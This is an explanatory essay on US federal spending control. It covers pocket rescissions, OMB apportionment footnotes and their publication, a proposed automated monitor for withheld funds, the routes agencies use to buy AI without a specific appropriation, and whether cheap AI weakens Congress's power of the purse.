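The legal dispute centres on section 1012(b) of the Act. Money that the president proposes to cancel "shall be made available for obligation unless" Congress completes a rescission bill within 45 days.

OMB first argues that the president may send a rescission message in late September because the Act sets no deadline for sending one. GAO objects to what the president does with the money afterwards, whatever the date of the message.

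OMB next argues that the president may withhold the money for the full 45 days, because nothing in the section tells him to release it sooner if it is about to expire. GAO replies that the section requires him to release the money unless Congress has cancelled it. An agency can't commit expired money, so he has to release it while the agency still has time to use it. A grant competition might need months and a bulk purchase a few days. OMB can fairly answer that GAO is adding a deadline that Congress did not write down.

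OMB's best textual evidence is the rule on deferrals. Congress expressly barred deferrals from running past the end of the fiscal year but set no such limit on rescissions, so OMB infers that Congress chose to leave rescissions unrestricted. This reading would have the odd result that a president could not delay spending past 30 September even for sound managerial reasons, but could eliminate the same money because he disliked the programme.

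The two offices also disagree about the Constitution, which requires a vote of both chambers and either the president's signature or a veto override to repeal a law. GAO compares the pocket rescission with the Line Item Veto Act, which let presidents cancel individual items in spending laws until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998. The administration answers that the president repeals nothing, since the money lapses on a date that Congress chose. This would be a good answer if the money lapsed because too few towns had applied for the water grants, but it is a poor one when the president told the agency not to spend it.

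Vought went further at his confirmation hearing in January 2025, saying that he agreed with Trump that the Impoundment Control Act is unconstitutional. On this view, an appropriation is only a ceiling, and a president who wants to spend less would not need to send Congress a message. William Rehnquist, who later became chief justice, considered the idea in 1969 as a lawyer in Nixon's Justice Department and found it extremely hard to justify when Congress had directed the president to spend.

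GAO acknowledges in *What is a "Pocket Rescission" and is It Legal?* (2025) that its position has changed since the 1970s, which it attributes to later Supreme Court decisions and amendments to the Act. Judge Ali disagreed with both offices. He appeared to conclude that the president can't withhold the money until Congress votes to cancel it, although presidents of both parties have for decades withheld money before such a vote.

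GAO's reading seems the best of the three. It preserves the 45-day pause that presidents have long used, whereas under OMB's reading the order to release the money has no effect if the money expires first. As of early October 2026, no court had upheld a pocket rescission on the merits, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*.

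### The message of September 2026

On Friday 25 September 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year, Trump proposed to cancel about $810 million from 11 accounts. OMB withheld the money by changing its apportionments. The House was in recess until after the November elections, so Congress had no practical chance to vote before the money expired. *Trump's $810 Million in Funding Cuts Are Unconstitutional* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that refugee resettlement accounted for $567 million. Most of the other cuts fell on services for immigrants and minorities and on climate programmes.

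A pocket rescission can only apply to money that the agency has not yet committed, so it works best after months of delay. One of the 11 cuts took $56.1 million of the $57.5 million that Congress had provided for housing counselling, according to the National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), so about 98% of the money was still uncommitted in the last week of the year.

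OMB can cause such delays itself by apportioning money late. In May it was withholding more than $2 billion that Congress had approved in February for over 30 education programmes that the administration wanted to eliminate (Lieberman, 2026, *Trump Holds Back $2 Billion for Education Grants. What Will Happen Next?*). A June complaint published by Protect Democracy (2026), a legal advocacy group, argued that the law requires OMB to apportion money and that it had not apportioned hundreds of millions of dollars for education research in time. Judges have been receptive to such claims, and in September they ruled against the administration in a suit over withheld education research money (Lieberman, 2026, *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*).

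If courts allowed both the slow apportionment and the late message, a president could cancel most one-year appropriations he disliked. That would change how Congress bargains. A spending bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the minority party has to agree to it. A rescission bill needs a simple majority, and a pocket rescission needs no votes. A minority that helps pass a budget would have to trust the president not to cancel its share of the deal in September.

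GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders on 29 September, repeated that the president could not withhold the money past the end of the fiscal year. Vought dismissed the letter the same day. By 2 October the administration faced at least three lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026), and no judge had ruled on whether the cancellation was legal.

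Housing groups sued first, on 29 September. Late the next day Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline for the housing money so that it would not expire while both sides argued, writing that she was "not presently in a position to grant or deny" the broader relief the groups wanted (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). The government objected that a court has no power to override a deadline set by Congress (Miller, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump's efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*). If the court had accepted that argument, the money Congress appropriated would have expired.

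An association of education grant recipients sued in Washington, D.C., over $24.9 million meant for the children of migrant families. A coalition of states sued in California, where the D.C. Circuit's ruling on who may sue does not bind the judge.

The plaintiffs have some advantages over the aid groups of 2025. The money is for domestic programmes, so the president can't argue that releasing it would interfere with foreign affairs. The housing groups also say that the administration is punishing them for their views, which would violate the First Amendment whatever the Impoundment Control Act means. But the Supreme Court also reasoned that the Act bars private suits to enforce an appropriation, and that could apply to housing as easily as to foreign aid.

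The administration had told the Supreme Court that the Act creates a "complex scheme of interbranch dialogue", which lawsuits by outsiders would disrupt. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research institute, replies that nobody can have a dialogue with five days left and the House away. It also points to a clause stating that the Act does not affect "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation" about an impoundment. The clause is the stronger argument because it bears on who is allowed to sue, while sending the message so late may only show bad faith.

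If outsiders can't sue, enforcement falls to the comptroller general, who could not have acted in time. Even if notice had gone to Congress on the day of the message, the 25-day wait would have lasted until 20 October, nearly three weeks after the money expired. Courts have generally refused to make expired money available again unless someone sued before it expired.

GAO also has only an acting head. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, described the acting head as "wary of suing the administration without direct congressional approval". The budget newsletter fedbudgetguy quotes her remark from a 9 October Politico story about Republicans who want GAO to sue.

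### What Congress has tried

Congress had anticipated the problem, and the year's spending package contained dozens of provisions meant to restrict the administration's control over funds, according to a February 2026 New York Times report cited by fedbudgetguy. One provision requires the education secretary to award several kinds of formula grant "on the date such funds become available for obligation", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Forward-Funded Federal Education Programs*. Formula grants are divided among recipients by a rule set in law. In July 2025 the administration had withheld more than $6 billion in school grants on the day they were due, and it didn't release them until weeks later. If the secretary complies with the new provision, little of that money will be left for a pocket rescission to cancel in September.

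OMB's communications director, Rachel Cauley, responded that "none of our executive authorities to control spending were compromised" by the bills, and called this a red line in the negotiations. fedbudgetguy took her to mean that OMB would ignore the provisions, though she claimed only that they took away no power OMB has. But OMB believes it has the power to make pocket rescissions, and the September message shows that the package did not change that view. Senator Jeff Merkley's proposal to ban pocket rescissions permanently failed in the Senate in January.

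Congress could still amend the Act, though the president could veto any amendment. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, such as barring messages late in the fiscal year, treating the disputed money as obligated so that it cannot expire, shortening the comptroller general's 25-day wait, or stating that private parties may sue.

Congress can also bargain with things the president wants. In the summer of 2025 Senate Democrats offered to speed up votes on Trump's nominees if he released research grants and foreign aid. Trump called the offer "political extortion" and refused, and the Senate left for its summer recess with more than 140 nominees still waiting. The majority party has far more to bargain with, because it decides what reaches the floor. But after the September message the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said many of his colleagues agreed with some of the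 cuts and he expected the courts to settle the matter.

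## Can legislators see public money moving as it happens?

In September 2026 the housing groups sued one day before their money was due to expire. They might have had months left if somebody had acted on OMB's apportionments, which often show why an agency has been slow to commit its money.

### What an apportionment contains

Each apportionment is a spreadsheet covering one account. Apportionments were originally meant to stop agencies from using up the year's money by spring and asking Congress for more. An agency may spend only the amounts stated in the apportionment, according to *Brief for Appellees* (Jacobson, Wirth and colleagues, 2026), a court filing by lawyers for two watchdog groups. An official who exceeds those amounts faces administrative penalties and even prosecution under the Antideficiency Act.

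OMB can attach footnotes to the apportioned amounts, and the conditions in them bind the agency just as the figures do. It can also put money on an "unallocated" line, where the agency can't use it until OMB issues a new apportionment.

Suppose OMB puts the $100 million for water grants on an unallocated line on 1 February. By law the document has to be online two business days later. The accounts would show no grants in February even in a normal year, because the towns would still be writing their applications. If the agency usually signs its agreements in June, someone looking only at the accounts would have no reason to worry until the June figures came out in late July or August.

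### One footnote, step by step

A footnote can hold money back even when the figures show it as released. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) reproduces one that OMB attached to an account at the Department of Health and Human Services for fiscal year 2025. The footnote makes the department's unobligated money available only "consistent with the latest agreed-upon spending plan" between the department and OMB. The spreadsheet therefore shows only the maximum, and the spending plan, a separate document, sets the actual limit.

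The footnote then requires the department to list its expected obligations by category, such as salaries or block grants, and give details of the grants it expects to make. The department must also describe how the plan fits the administration's priorities, although Congress had already set its own priorities by passing the appropriation. It must propose any change to the plan in writing at least five business days before it commits the money. Until the two sides agree on a plan, the department may pay only salaries and whatever else the law requires it to pay, so a programme whose grants are discretionary would get nothing.

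OMB must publish a reason for each such footnote, and its reason here was that it needed a plan to understand how the department intended to use the money. That would justify making the department send OMB a plan, but not making it wait for OMB to agree to the plan. Many earlier footnotes had released the money once OMB received the plan.

Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) gives the example of an account with $510 million whose approved plan covers only $232 million. The agency can't use the other $278 million, and a legislator who had the apportionment but not the plan would have no way of knowing.

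### How the documents became public, and then didn't

Until 2022 OMB did not ordinarily share apportionments outside the executive branch, and Judge Karen Henderson wrote in a D.C. Circuit (2025) statement that this made it harder for Congress to track its appropriations. In 2019 OMB used apportionments to stop the Defense Department from spending about $214 million in security aid for Ukraine. GAO found this unlawful, but only after a whistleblower complained. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Improve Its Capacity for Oversight*, testimony for a watchdog group, Hempowicz asked Congress to make OMB publish apportionments and their footnotes.

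In March 2022, Congress required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to post each apportionment in a machine-readable format, with its footnotes and the reasons for them. Congress made the requirement permanent that December. OMB opened a public database in July 2022 and kept it up to date for nearly three years.

On 24 March 2025 OMB took the database down. Five days later Vought told Congress that the database would not return, because it disclosed "sensitive, predecisional, and deliberative information" and might endanger national security. Predecisional material means drafts and internal advice, which agencies can usually keep private so that officials can speak frankly. The Justice Department added that the 2022 law infringed the president's authority to withhold privileged information. In a court filing, OMB (2025) cited Vought's view that publication had made OMB less effective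 at supervising agencies, and his offer to keep working with Congress to provide information that might interest lawmakers. The offer is of limited use because a committee would have to guess which of several thousand documents to ask for.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, sued on 8 April, and Protect Democracy sued on 14 April. Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled for both on 21 July. He reasoned that an apportionment is a final and binding decision, so it can't be predecisional. He also reasoned that Congress wasn't taking over the president's job, because the law requires OMB to show its apportionments but doesn't tell it how to apportion money. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend his order, and OMB restored the database on 15 August, after nearly five months offline.

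OMB's better argument was that officials would speak less frankly if they expected their words to be published. But OMB can still advise agencies in confidence, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, and has to publish only the terms it makes legally binding.

The restored files were incomplete. Of the 2,245 apportionments that OMB approved between 24 March and 5 September, CREW found at least 131 (5.8%) with a binding footnote that depended on an unpublished spend plan. It had found such footnotes in less than 0.25% (at most 55) of the 22,361 approved in the previous three and a half years. OMB did not dispute the counts, but argued that the plans had only informed its decisions and that the Biden administration had not published spend plans either.

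Judge Sullivan rejected both arguments on 28 January 2026. He held that when a binding footnote makes money depend on a plan's contents, the plan becomes part of the apportionment and OMB must post it. He ordered OMB to publish every such plan since March 2025 and all future ones. Fiscal year 2025 had ended four months earlier, so any one-year money that those plans had held back had expired.

In May CREW asked the court to set compliance deadlines. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Office of Management* lists further orders on 26 June and 22 July. By October, Protect Democracy's website included spend plans that OMB had incorporated into apportionments.

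OMB's appeal was still before the D.C. Circuit in mid-August 2026, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's page on the case. OMB argues that the disclosure law is unconstitutional and that the two groups had no right to sue, because the whole public lost the same information they did. The appeals court has long let groups sue when a statute entitles the public to information they would use. If it changed course, the duty to publish might survive without anyone outside the government being able to enforce it. The Supreme Court's 2025 order left the Impoundment Control Act in roughly that position.

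### The other windows

Legislators have other public sources on spending. The best known is USAspending, a government website that Congress ordered in 2006 to list federal contracts and grants. A 2014 law added data on the accounts that pay for them. The Treasury separately reports the cash that leaves the government.

| Source | Delay | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apportionments | Two business days | How much an agency may spend, when and on what conditions | Whether the agency then spends it |
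| Spend plans | No fixed date in practice | Intended spending by category or grant | Plans that no binding footnote incorporates |
| USAspending: awards | Days for most contracts, 90 days for defence contracts, weeks for grants | Who received how much, and for what | Applicants who lost, and awards the agency never made |
| USAspending: accounts | A month or more after the month covered | Obligations and payments from each account | Why spending is slow |
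| Daily Treasury Statement | One business day | Cash paid out, in broad categories | Which year's appropriation the cash came from |
| Monthly Treasury Statement | About eight business days after the month ends | Payments by department and larger programme | New commitments, and many small programmes |

The fastest Treasury data are among the least useful for finding an impoundment, because payments can come years after awards, and a programme that has stopped making awards may still be paying out money. The account data on USAspending are more useful because they include obligations, but some agencies submit their data late or leave fields blank. Only the apportionment shows that OMB, rather than the agency, is holding the money.

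### What outsiders found in the files

OMB's database met the legal requirement but was awkward to use. Protect Democracy spent ten months building OpenOMB, a website that copies the files and lets anyone search them by agency, account or footnote. It opened in October 2024 and received about 41,000 page views before OMB took its database down in March. Congressional staff and journalists were among the users.

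Protect Democracy's October 2026 scorecard covers the fiscal year that had just ended. The group counted 182 apportionments that incorporated spend plans and 167 that held funds on unallocated lines. OMB kept $1.9 billion for foreign disaster response on such a line until 11 June. OMB has 30 days to apportion money after an appropriation becomes law, but it missed that deadline for 164 appropriations. It did not apportion $202 million for international peacekeeping until 11 September, 19 days before the money expired.

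In another 219 apportionments, footnotes required the agency to follow the president's executive orders when using the money. Under one footnote, housing officials awarding grants for homeless people had to follow an order on crime and homelessness or face penalties meant for overspending. A federal court struck down one of these footnotes in 2026.

These totals overstate the number of separate disputes, because OMB revises apportionments during the year and the group counts each version. The student aid administration account makes up 15 of the 182. A spend plan may also release every dollar. Protect Democracy is suing OMB and calls all of these practices abuses, but it works from published files, which a sceptical committee can check.

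Congress funded the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health in late January 2026. By mid-March, *Science* was reporting that OMB had used apportionment, normally a routine step, to slow the release of the money, and that scientists feared the agencies would spend far less than Congress had provided, according to the summary on fedbudgetguy. Legislators therefore knew of the problem with more than six months of the fiscal year left. The year before, GAO did not report on the health institutes' missing grants until August. Knowing about a delay does not guarantee an explanation, however. In April, Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican senator, told Vought that lawmakers were "not getting any answers" about hundreds of millions of dollars that had failed to reach state anti-poverty programmes.

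### What an automated monitor could catch

Since the files are machine-readable, a fairly simple program could check every account each night. It could list appropriations that OMB has not apportioned after 30 days, money on unallocated lines, and footnotes containing the words "agreed-upon". A language model could find footnotes that have the same effect but use different words.

Those checks look at what OMB permits. To find out whether agencies are spending, a program could compare each account's pace with the year before:

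1. Divide the year's obligations so far by the money available for the year.
2. Do the same for the same date last year.
3. Flag the account if this year's share is less than 60% of last year's.

Suppose a programme awards grants all year round. By the end of March last year, it had committed $50 million of its $100 million, or 50%. This year Congress gave it $120 million, and by the end of March it has committed $30 million, or 25%. That is half of last year's pace, so the software flags it. Comparing dollars alone would have missed the slowdown, because $30 million is exactly 60% of $50 million, which is not low enough to trigger a flag. The March figures would appear in late April or May, leaving the committee about five months to act.

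Many lawful delays would also trigger the rule. Congress may have passed the budget three months later than last year, or a shutdown may have closed the agency for six weeks. The agency may have signed one very large contract in February last year and plan to sign its successor in May. A new statute may require it to rewrite the rules of a competition before inviting applications. Disaster funds go out slowly in a year with few disasters, and an agency with money that lasts several years may reasonably wait for better applications. The Impoundment Control Act also allows some deferrals. Counting from the date of the appropriation instead of 1 October would remove the false alarms caused by late budgets, but a person would have to check most of the others.

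Even a good rule would mostly flag accounts that OMB is handling lawfully, because most accounts are. Suppose OMB is unlawfully holding money in 20 of 1,000 accounts, and the rule catches 16 of them but also flags 98 (10%) of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 flags, or 14%, are correct. Now suppose the program keeps only the flagged accounts that also have an unallocated line or an "agreed-upon" footnote, leaving 12 of the 16 and five of the 98. About 71% of the flags are then correct, and a committee's staff could call the agencies about all 17 in a few days. The improvement would shrink if OMB put such footnotes on nearly every account.

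The rule also can't flag the water grants before June, because last year's share was zero until then, and accounts that commit their money late in the year are the easiest targets for a pocket rescission. A bad previous year would also distort the comparison. For the National Institutes of Health, a monitor that compared 2026 with 2025 would use a year with an $8 billion shortfall as its baseline, so it should use an average of several earlier years instead.

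Any such monitor depends on OMB continuing to publish. When the database went down in March 2025, OpenOMB could show only the files it had already collected. A program could at least flag a gap in new files as a warning. OMB approved about 19 apportionments per working day that spring and summer, so a week without a new file would be very unusual.

An instruction that OMB never writes down is harder to detect. OMB needs to put a condition in a footnote only if it wants the Antideficiency Act's penalties to enforce it. An agency head whom the president can dismiss may hold money back after a phone call. The apportionment would then show the full amount as released, and the slow pace of obligations might be the only public sign that the agency was holding money back.

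## How can an executive pay for AI without a specific vote?

An executive can also spend money on things Congress never discussed, usually without breaking any law. Suppose the agency that awards the water grants wants a $3 million model to score its 900 applications. No appropriation mentions the model, and OMB's apportionment probably wouldn't either. The agency may still have several ways to pay for it, because since the 1930s Congress has been passing laws that let agencies adjust their spending without another vote.

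| Route | Legal basis | Ceiling | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum: one appropriation for many activities | The appropriation itself | The lump sum | None, unless a law requires it |
| Reprogramming: moving money within an account | The agency's discretion over a lump sum | The account's total | Often about two weeks beforehand, above a threshold |
| Transfer: moving money between accounts | A statute that permits it | Set by that statute | Usually beforehand; "promptly" for the Pentagon's general authority |
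| Economy Act order: paying another agency for goods or services | Economy Act of 1932 | The ordering agency's available money | None |
| Working capital fund: a pool that offices pay into for shared services | The fund's own statute | What the offices pay in | Varies by fund |
| Technology Modernization Fund: central money for IT projects | A 2017 law | The fund's balance | A public list of projects |
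| Other transaction agreement for a Pentagon prototype | Title 10, section 4022 | No overall limit | 30 days beforehand, for prototypes over $500 million (as of July 2025) |

### Using money the agency already has

An agency could pay for an AI model from a lump sum for running costs. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review how an agency divides a lump sum. The Pentagon made its first commitment to OpenAI in June 2025 from that year's research and development appropriation, according to HigherGov's contracts database entry *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*.

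If the agency had told the appropriations committees it would spend the $3 million on site inspections, spending it on the model instead would be a reprogramming. Notice rules vary by department. The Department of Health and Human Services has long had to give the committees about two weeks' notice before shifting more than $500,000 or 10% of a programme's money, whichever is less.

A transfer needs explicit permission in a statute. Congress gives the Pentagon general transfer authority each year, capped at between $6 billion and $8 billion in fiscal years 2022 to 2025. The money must go to an unforeseen, higher-priority need, and never to something Congress has refused to fund. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked to move about $4.3 billion, partly to cover higher personnel and operating costs. In Breaking Defense's *What options does the Pentagon have* (2026), Elaine McCusker, a former acting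 Pentagon comptroller, said the department was close to its cap.

By custom the Pentagon waits for the committees to approve such requests, but the committees can't legally stop it from acting without their approval. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't block an executive action without passing a law, which rules out a veto by a committee. In 2020 the department moved $3.8 billion to pay for the border wall over objections from members of both parties.

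A working capital fund is an internal fund that offices pay into in return for services like computing. It can often keep unspent money longer than a one-year appropriation would allow. A 2017 law let the largest agencies create such funds for IT and keep the money for three years. Congress has let the Small Business Administration, for example, put up to 3% of two of its appropriations into one. If the water agency bought its model this way, its accounts might show only a payment for IT services.

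The same law created the Technology Modernization Fund. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the fund, and a board of officials chooses the projects. Agencies normally repay at least part of the money. Congress put $1 billion into the fund in 2021 without choosing the projects. In 2024, the board awarded the State Department $18.2 million for two projects, including one to use generative AI in diplomacy. Legislators can at least look up what the board has funded. They also barred the fund from making new awards after December 2025 unless Congress extended it.

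### Paying through another agency

The Economy Act lets one agency order goods or services from another if the ordering agency has the money, the order is in the government's interest, and a private company couldn't supply them as conveniently or cheaply. The money keeps its original restrictions, so an agency can't lawfully use an order to buy something its own appropriation doesn't allow.

In 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) signed an agreement under the Act with the Pentagon office for nuclear, chemical and biological defence. The stated purpose of NIH's *Interagency Agreement* (2026) is to transfer NIH funds to that office, which will award contracts, grants and other transactions for drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment against pandemics and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The agreement itself commits no money. NIH sends money later,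 order by order, on a Treasury form, and must check that each order fits NIH's own legal powers. The agreement has no dollar limit, runs until 30 September 2036, and doesn't require either side to notify Congress.

Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, made the agreement public on 3 September. She alleged that it "could give the Department access to billions of dollars" meant for medical research (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds*, 2026). Her office said NIH had disclosed the agreement only after Democratic staff pressed for information (Gould, *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use*, 2026). Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chair, replied the next day that "not one dollar has been transferred" (House Appropriations Committee, *Cole Corrects Democrat Falsehoods on Interagency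 Transfers*, 2026). He called the agreement routine and said NIH's director had assured him that no money would leave basic medical research for unrelated Pentagon work. The Pentagon released the text the same day and confirmed that the two sides had signed it about a month earlier (Ars Technica, *NIH to use part of its budget*, 2026).

DeLauro and Cole could both be right. The agreement's text supports DeLauro's claim that it could move billions, because it sets no limit and the NIH institute involved has an annual budget of around $7 billion, according to Common Dreams. But the text doesn't show that anyone planned to move that much, and Nature's *Revealed* (2026) put the projects at hundreds of millions of dollars. DeLauro also linked the agreement to the cost of the war with Iran. The text covers only medical research and equipment, so NIH's money couldn't lawfully buy fuel for ships.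 It could indirectly ease pressure on the Pentagon's budget by paying for research the Pentagon would otherwise have funded.

Cole's point that no money had moved is also less reassuring than it sounds. A committee can still object if it learns of an agreement before the first order, but this one learned of it about a month late, and only because staff asked. Nothing in the agreement requires anyone to tell the committee about the first order either.

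An agency could buy AI the same way, though the agreement isn't about AI. The water agency could send its $3 million to a Pentagon office that has experience with AI contracts, and that office might then sign an other transaction agreement with a company. A legislator would have to connect records from two departments to find the model.

Other disputes in 2026 also involve both established facts and suspicions. fedbudgetguy lists a June report that the administration had moved $352 million out of Secret Service personnel and training. Senators, including the Republican Thom Tillis, suspected that the money was paying for the president's new ballroom. In July two Democrats accused the Energy Department of using carbon-capture funds to prop up coal plants. In October the White House itself announced that it would send $90 each to more than 20 million older Americans, using money set aside to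 improve Medicare.

### Agreements outside the procurement rules

In 1989 Congress allowed the Pentagon's research agency to use other transaction agreements, and it later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. Officials and the company negotiate the terms instead of using the government's standard ones. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through prototype and production agreements in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. GovWin IQ's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025*, a market analysis, describes spending as steady, with a dip in 2025. In March 2025 the defence secretary made these agreements the default for purchases under the department's software development process.

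To use one for a prototype, the Pentagon must meet at least one of four conditions:

- a "nontraditional" defence contractor or a non-profit research institution takes part to a significant extent;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- the company shares the cost;
- a senior official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

The first condition is looser than it sounds, since GAO's list of nontraditional contractors includes Microsoft.

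GAO found that the Pentagon doesn't know how many prototypes led to production. In the data for the department's 2023 report to Congress, officials had listed 48 standard production contracts as following from prototypes, but only seven did. About half the prototype money goes through consortia, which are groups of companies and universities with a central manager. Of 2,431 consortium records, 395 (16%) wrongly named the manager as the vendor doing the work, though the officials who run the agreements usually have the right names in their own files. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the research office at the department's headquarters estimates it knows about only 70% to 80% of what the military services are developing in fields such as AI.

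In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO (2025)). The ceilings totaled $800 million, but the law required 30 days' notice to Congress only for a single prototype project expected to cost more than $500 million. Officials had reason to try several suppliers, so the separate awards don't prove that they split one project to avoid the rule.

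The ceilings are also a poor guide to spending. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov lists the same opening figure for Anthropic and Google. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the one-year OpenAI award with big IT contracts that spread their money over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. By 31 March 2026, however, the Pentagon had extended the OpenAI agreement to June 2027 and raised its recorded value by one dollar. In October 2025 Cyber Command made OpenAI a larger commitment, $3.5 million for "AI platform training", under a less publicised agreement, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*.

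In early 2026 the terms of these agreements mattered more than the sums. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and cancelled its $200 million agreement, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic sued, and in August a judge ruled in its favour, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A week later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). Anthropic was also contesting a separate designation under another statute, which may explain his statement.

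By May the War Department had announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Officials and a company were negotiating over whether the military could use AI for mass surveillance, and Congress had no vote on the contract. If a contract permits every lawful use, the only outside limits are in the law, so a legislator who wants a narrower limit has to get it enacted.

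### AI for a dollar

In 2025 GSA negotiated deals that let agencies get commercial AI for almost nothing. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and xAI charged $0.42 per agency for its Grok models (GSA (2025); GSA (2025)).

A long-standing rule forbids an agency to augment its appropriation with outside money or resources unless a statute permits it. Otherwise a department that Congress had refused to fund could ask a company to pay instead. A related law bans voluntary services except in emergencies, but GAO has long allowed an agency to accept free services from a company that agrees in writing never to ask for payment. A $1 licence is probably easier to defend than a free service, because the agency is making a purchase, though at a very low price. xAI also offered engineers to help agencies set up Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI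 Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. The case that an agency was augmenting its appropriation would be much stronger if a company's engineers did work that Congress had declined to fund.

A lawful $1 deal can escape a budget review because most reviews start at a dollar threshold. Federal staff can buy things for up to $15,000 with little paperwork, and whether an agency has to give notice of a reprogramming depends on how much money it moves. If the water agency scored its applications with a $1 model instead of a $3 million one, the purchase would fall below all of those thresholds, but the model would have the same influence over which towns got money.

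The price may rise once staff depend on the tool. In September 2026 GSA announced that from October agencies would pay OpenAI based on how much they used its models, at a 50% discount and with no minimum order. If a department has 50,000 staff who each use $15 of AI a month after the discount, its bill would rise from $1 a year to $9 million. By the time a committee sees the larger figure, the department may have redesigned its work around the tool, so that refusing the money would disrupt services.

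GSA also credits its AI deals with saving about $1.4 billion. Agencies would surely have bought less AI at full price. To buy the same amount, they would have had to ask Congress for the money or cut something else, and legislators might have asked what the AI was for.

### Notice without line items

A separate budget line for each AI tool would work badly. Agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. Officials planning in spring 2025 for fiscal year 2027 didn't know about the $1 deals, and GSA was already replacing some of those deals when the fiscal year began. A Pentagon budget line for Claude would have been useless after February 2026. Space Force officials told GAO that an other transaction agreement had cut two or three months from a selection process expected to take five. Congress also created most of these powers, so an agency that uses them is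 generally doing what legislators allowed.

Congress could keep that flexibility and still require notice. After *Chadha* it can't make spending depend on a committee's approval, but it can require an agency to notify the committee and wait before spending. The most useful change would be to base notice on what a system does instead of what it costs. An agency would have to tell its committees before AI began to rank applicants, refuse benefits or select people for investigation, even if the licence cost $0.42. Agencies could try to evade this by describing the output as advice, so the rule should cover any score an official sees before deciding.

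For larger sums, Congress could count related agreements together, which would have put the four AI awards of 2025 above the $500 million threshold. It could also require agencies to send committees each Economy Act order within a few days. NIH already has to fill in the form, so sending a copy would take little work. For other transaction agreements, a quarterly list could give each agreement's ceiling, the amount committed so far and the company doing the work. The responsible officials already have most of this information on file.

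Too many notices would be nearly as bad as none, because a committee that received one about every transcription tool would soon stop reading them.

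## Does control of money matter less when AI makes governing cheap?

Congress can't stop an agency from using a $0.42 licence by withholding the money for it. In 1796 Representative William Giles said that appropriations let Congress "check, by refusing money, any mischief" in any department. Justice Samuel Alito quoted Giles in his dissent in the Supreme Court case *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), which concerned an agency that doesn't need an annual appropriation. If AI makes some kinds of mischief almost free, Congress will no longer be able to check them by refusing money.

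### The argument and its condition

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Refusing money for an activity stops the executive only if the activity costs more than the executive can find elsewhere.
- AI lowers the cost of many activities.
- Refusing money therefore stops fewer of them.

A legislature can stop an activity by refusing to fund it when the activity's yearly cost (C) exceeds the money the executive can already redirect to it (D). D includes money available lawfully, through routes such as transfers and working capital funds, plus whatever the executive is willing to divert unlawfully because it expects nobody to stop it.

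Suppose a president wants 1,000 analysts to search tax, travel and benefit records for people to investigate. At $150,000 each, they cost $150 million a year. If Congress refuses to fund them and the president can redirect $20 million, he can hire only 133. If software can do the same work for $5 million, he can pay for all of it and have $15 million left. But the $20 million also has to cover everything else Congress has refused to fund, and it would pay for only four programs at that price.

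### How cheap is government AI?

According to Rozenshtein, 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for analysing video, can do work that once required 2,000. At that ratio, 10 people could replace the 1,000 analysts for $1.5 million in pay, leaving $3.5 million of the assumed $5 million for software and computing. But the Maven figure covers only staff, not what the Pentagon pays for the software.

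Some AI work costs even less. Rozenshtein reports that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an offer to resign. Anyone can download Llama 2 for free. Officials would once have needed a large staff to read the replies, and Congress could have refused to fund that staff.

The $1 deals are weaker evidence, because the companies set those prices to win customers. In the example, refusing money would work again only if the software cost more than $20,000 a year for each analyst it replaced. A chatbot subscription costs far less, but agents that run all day on the most capable models could cost more.

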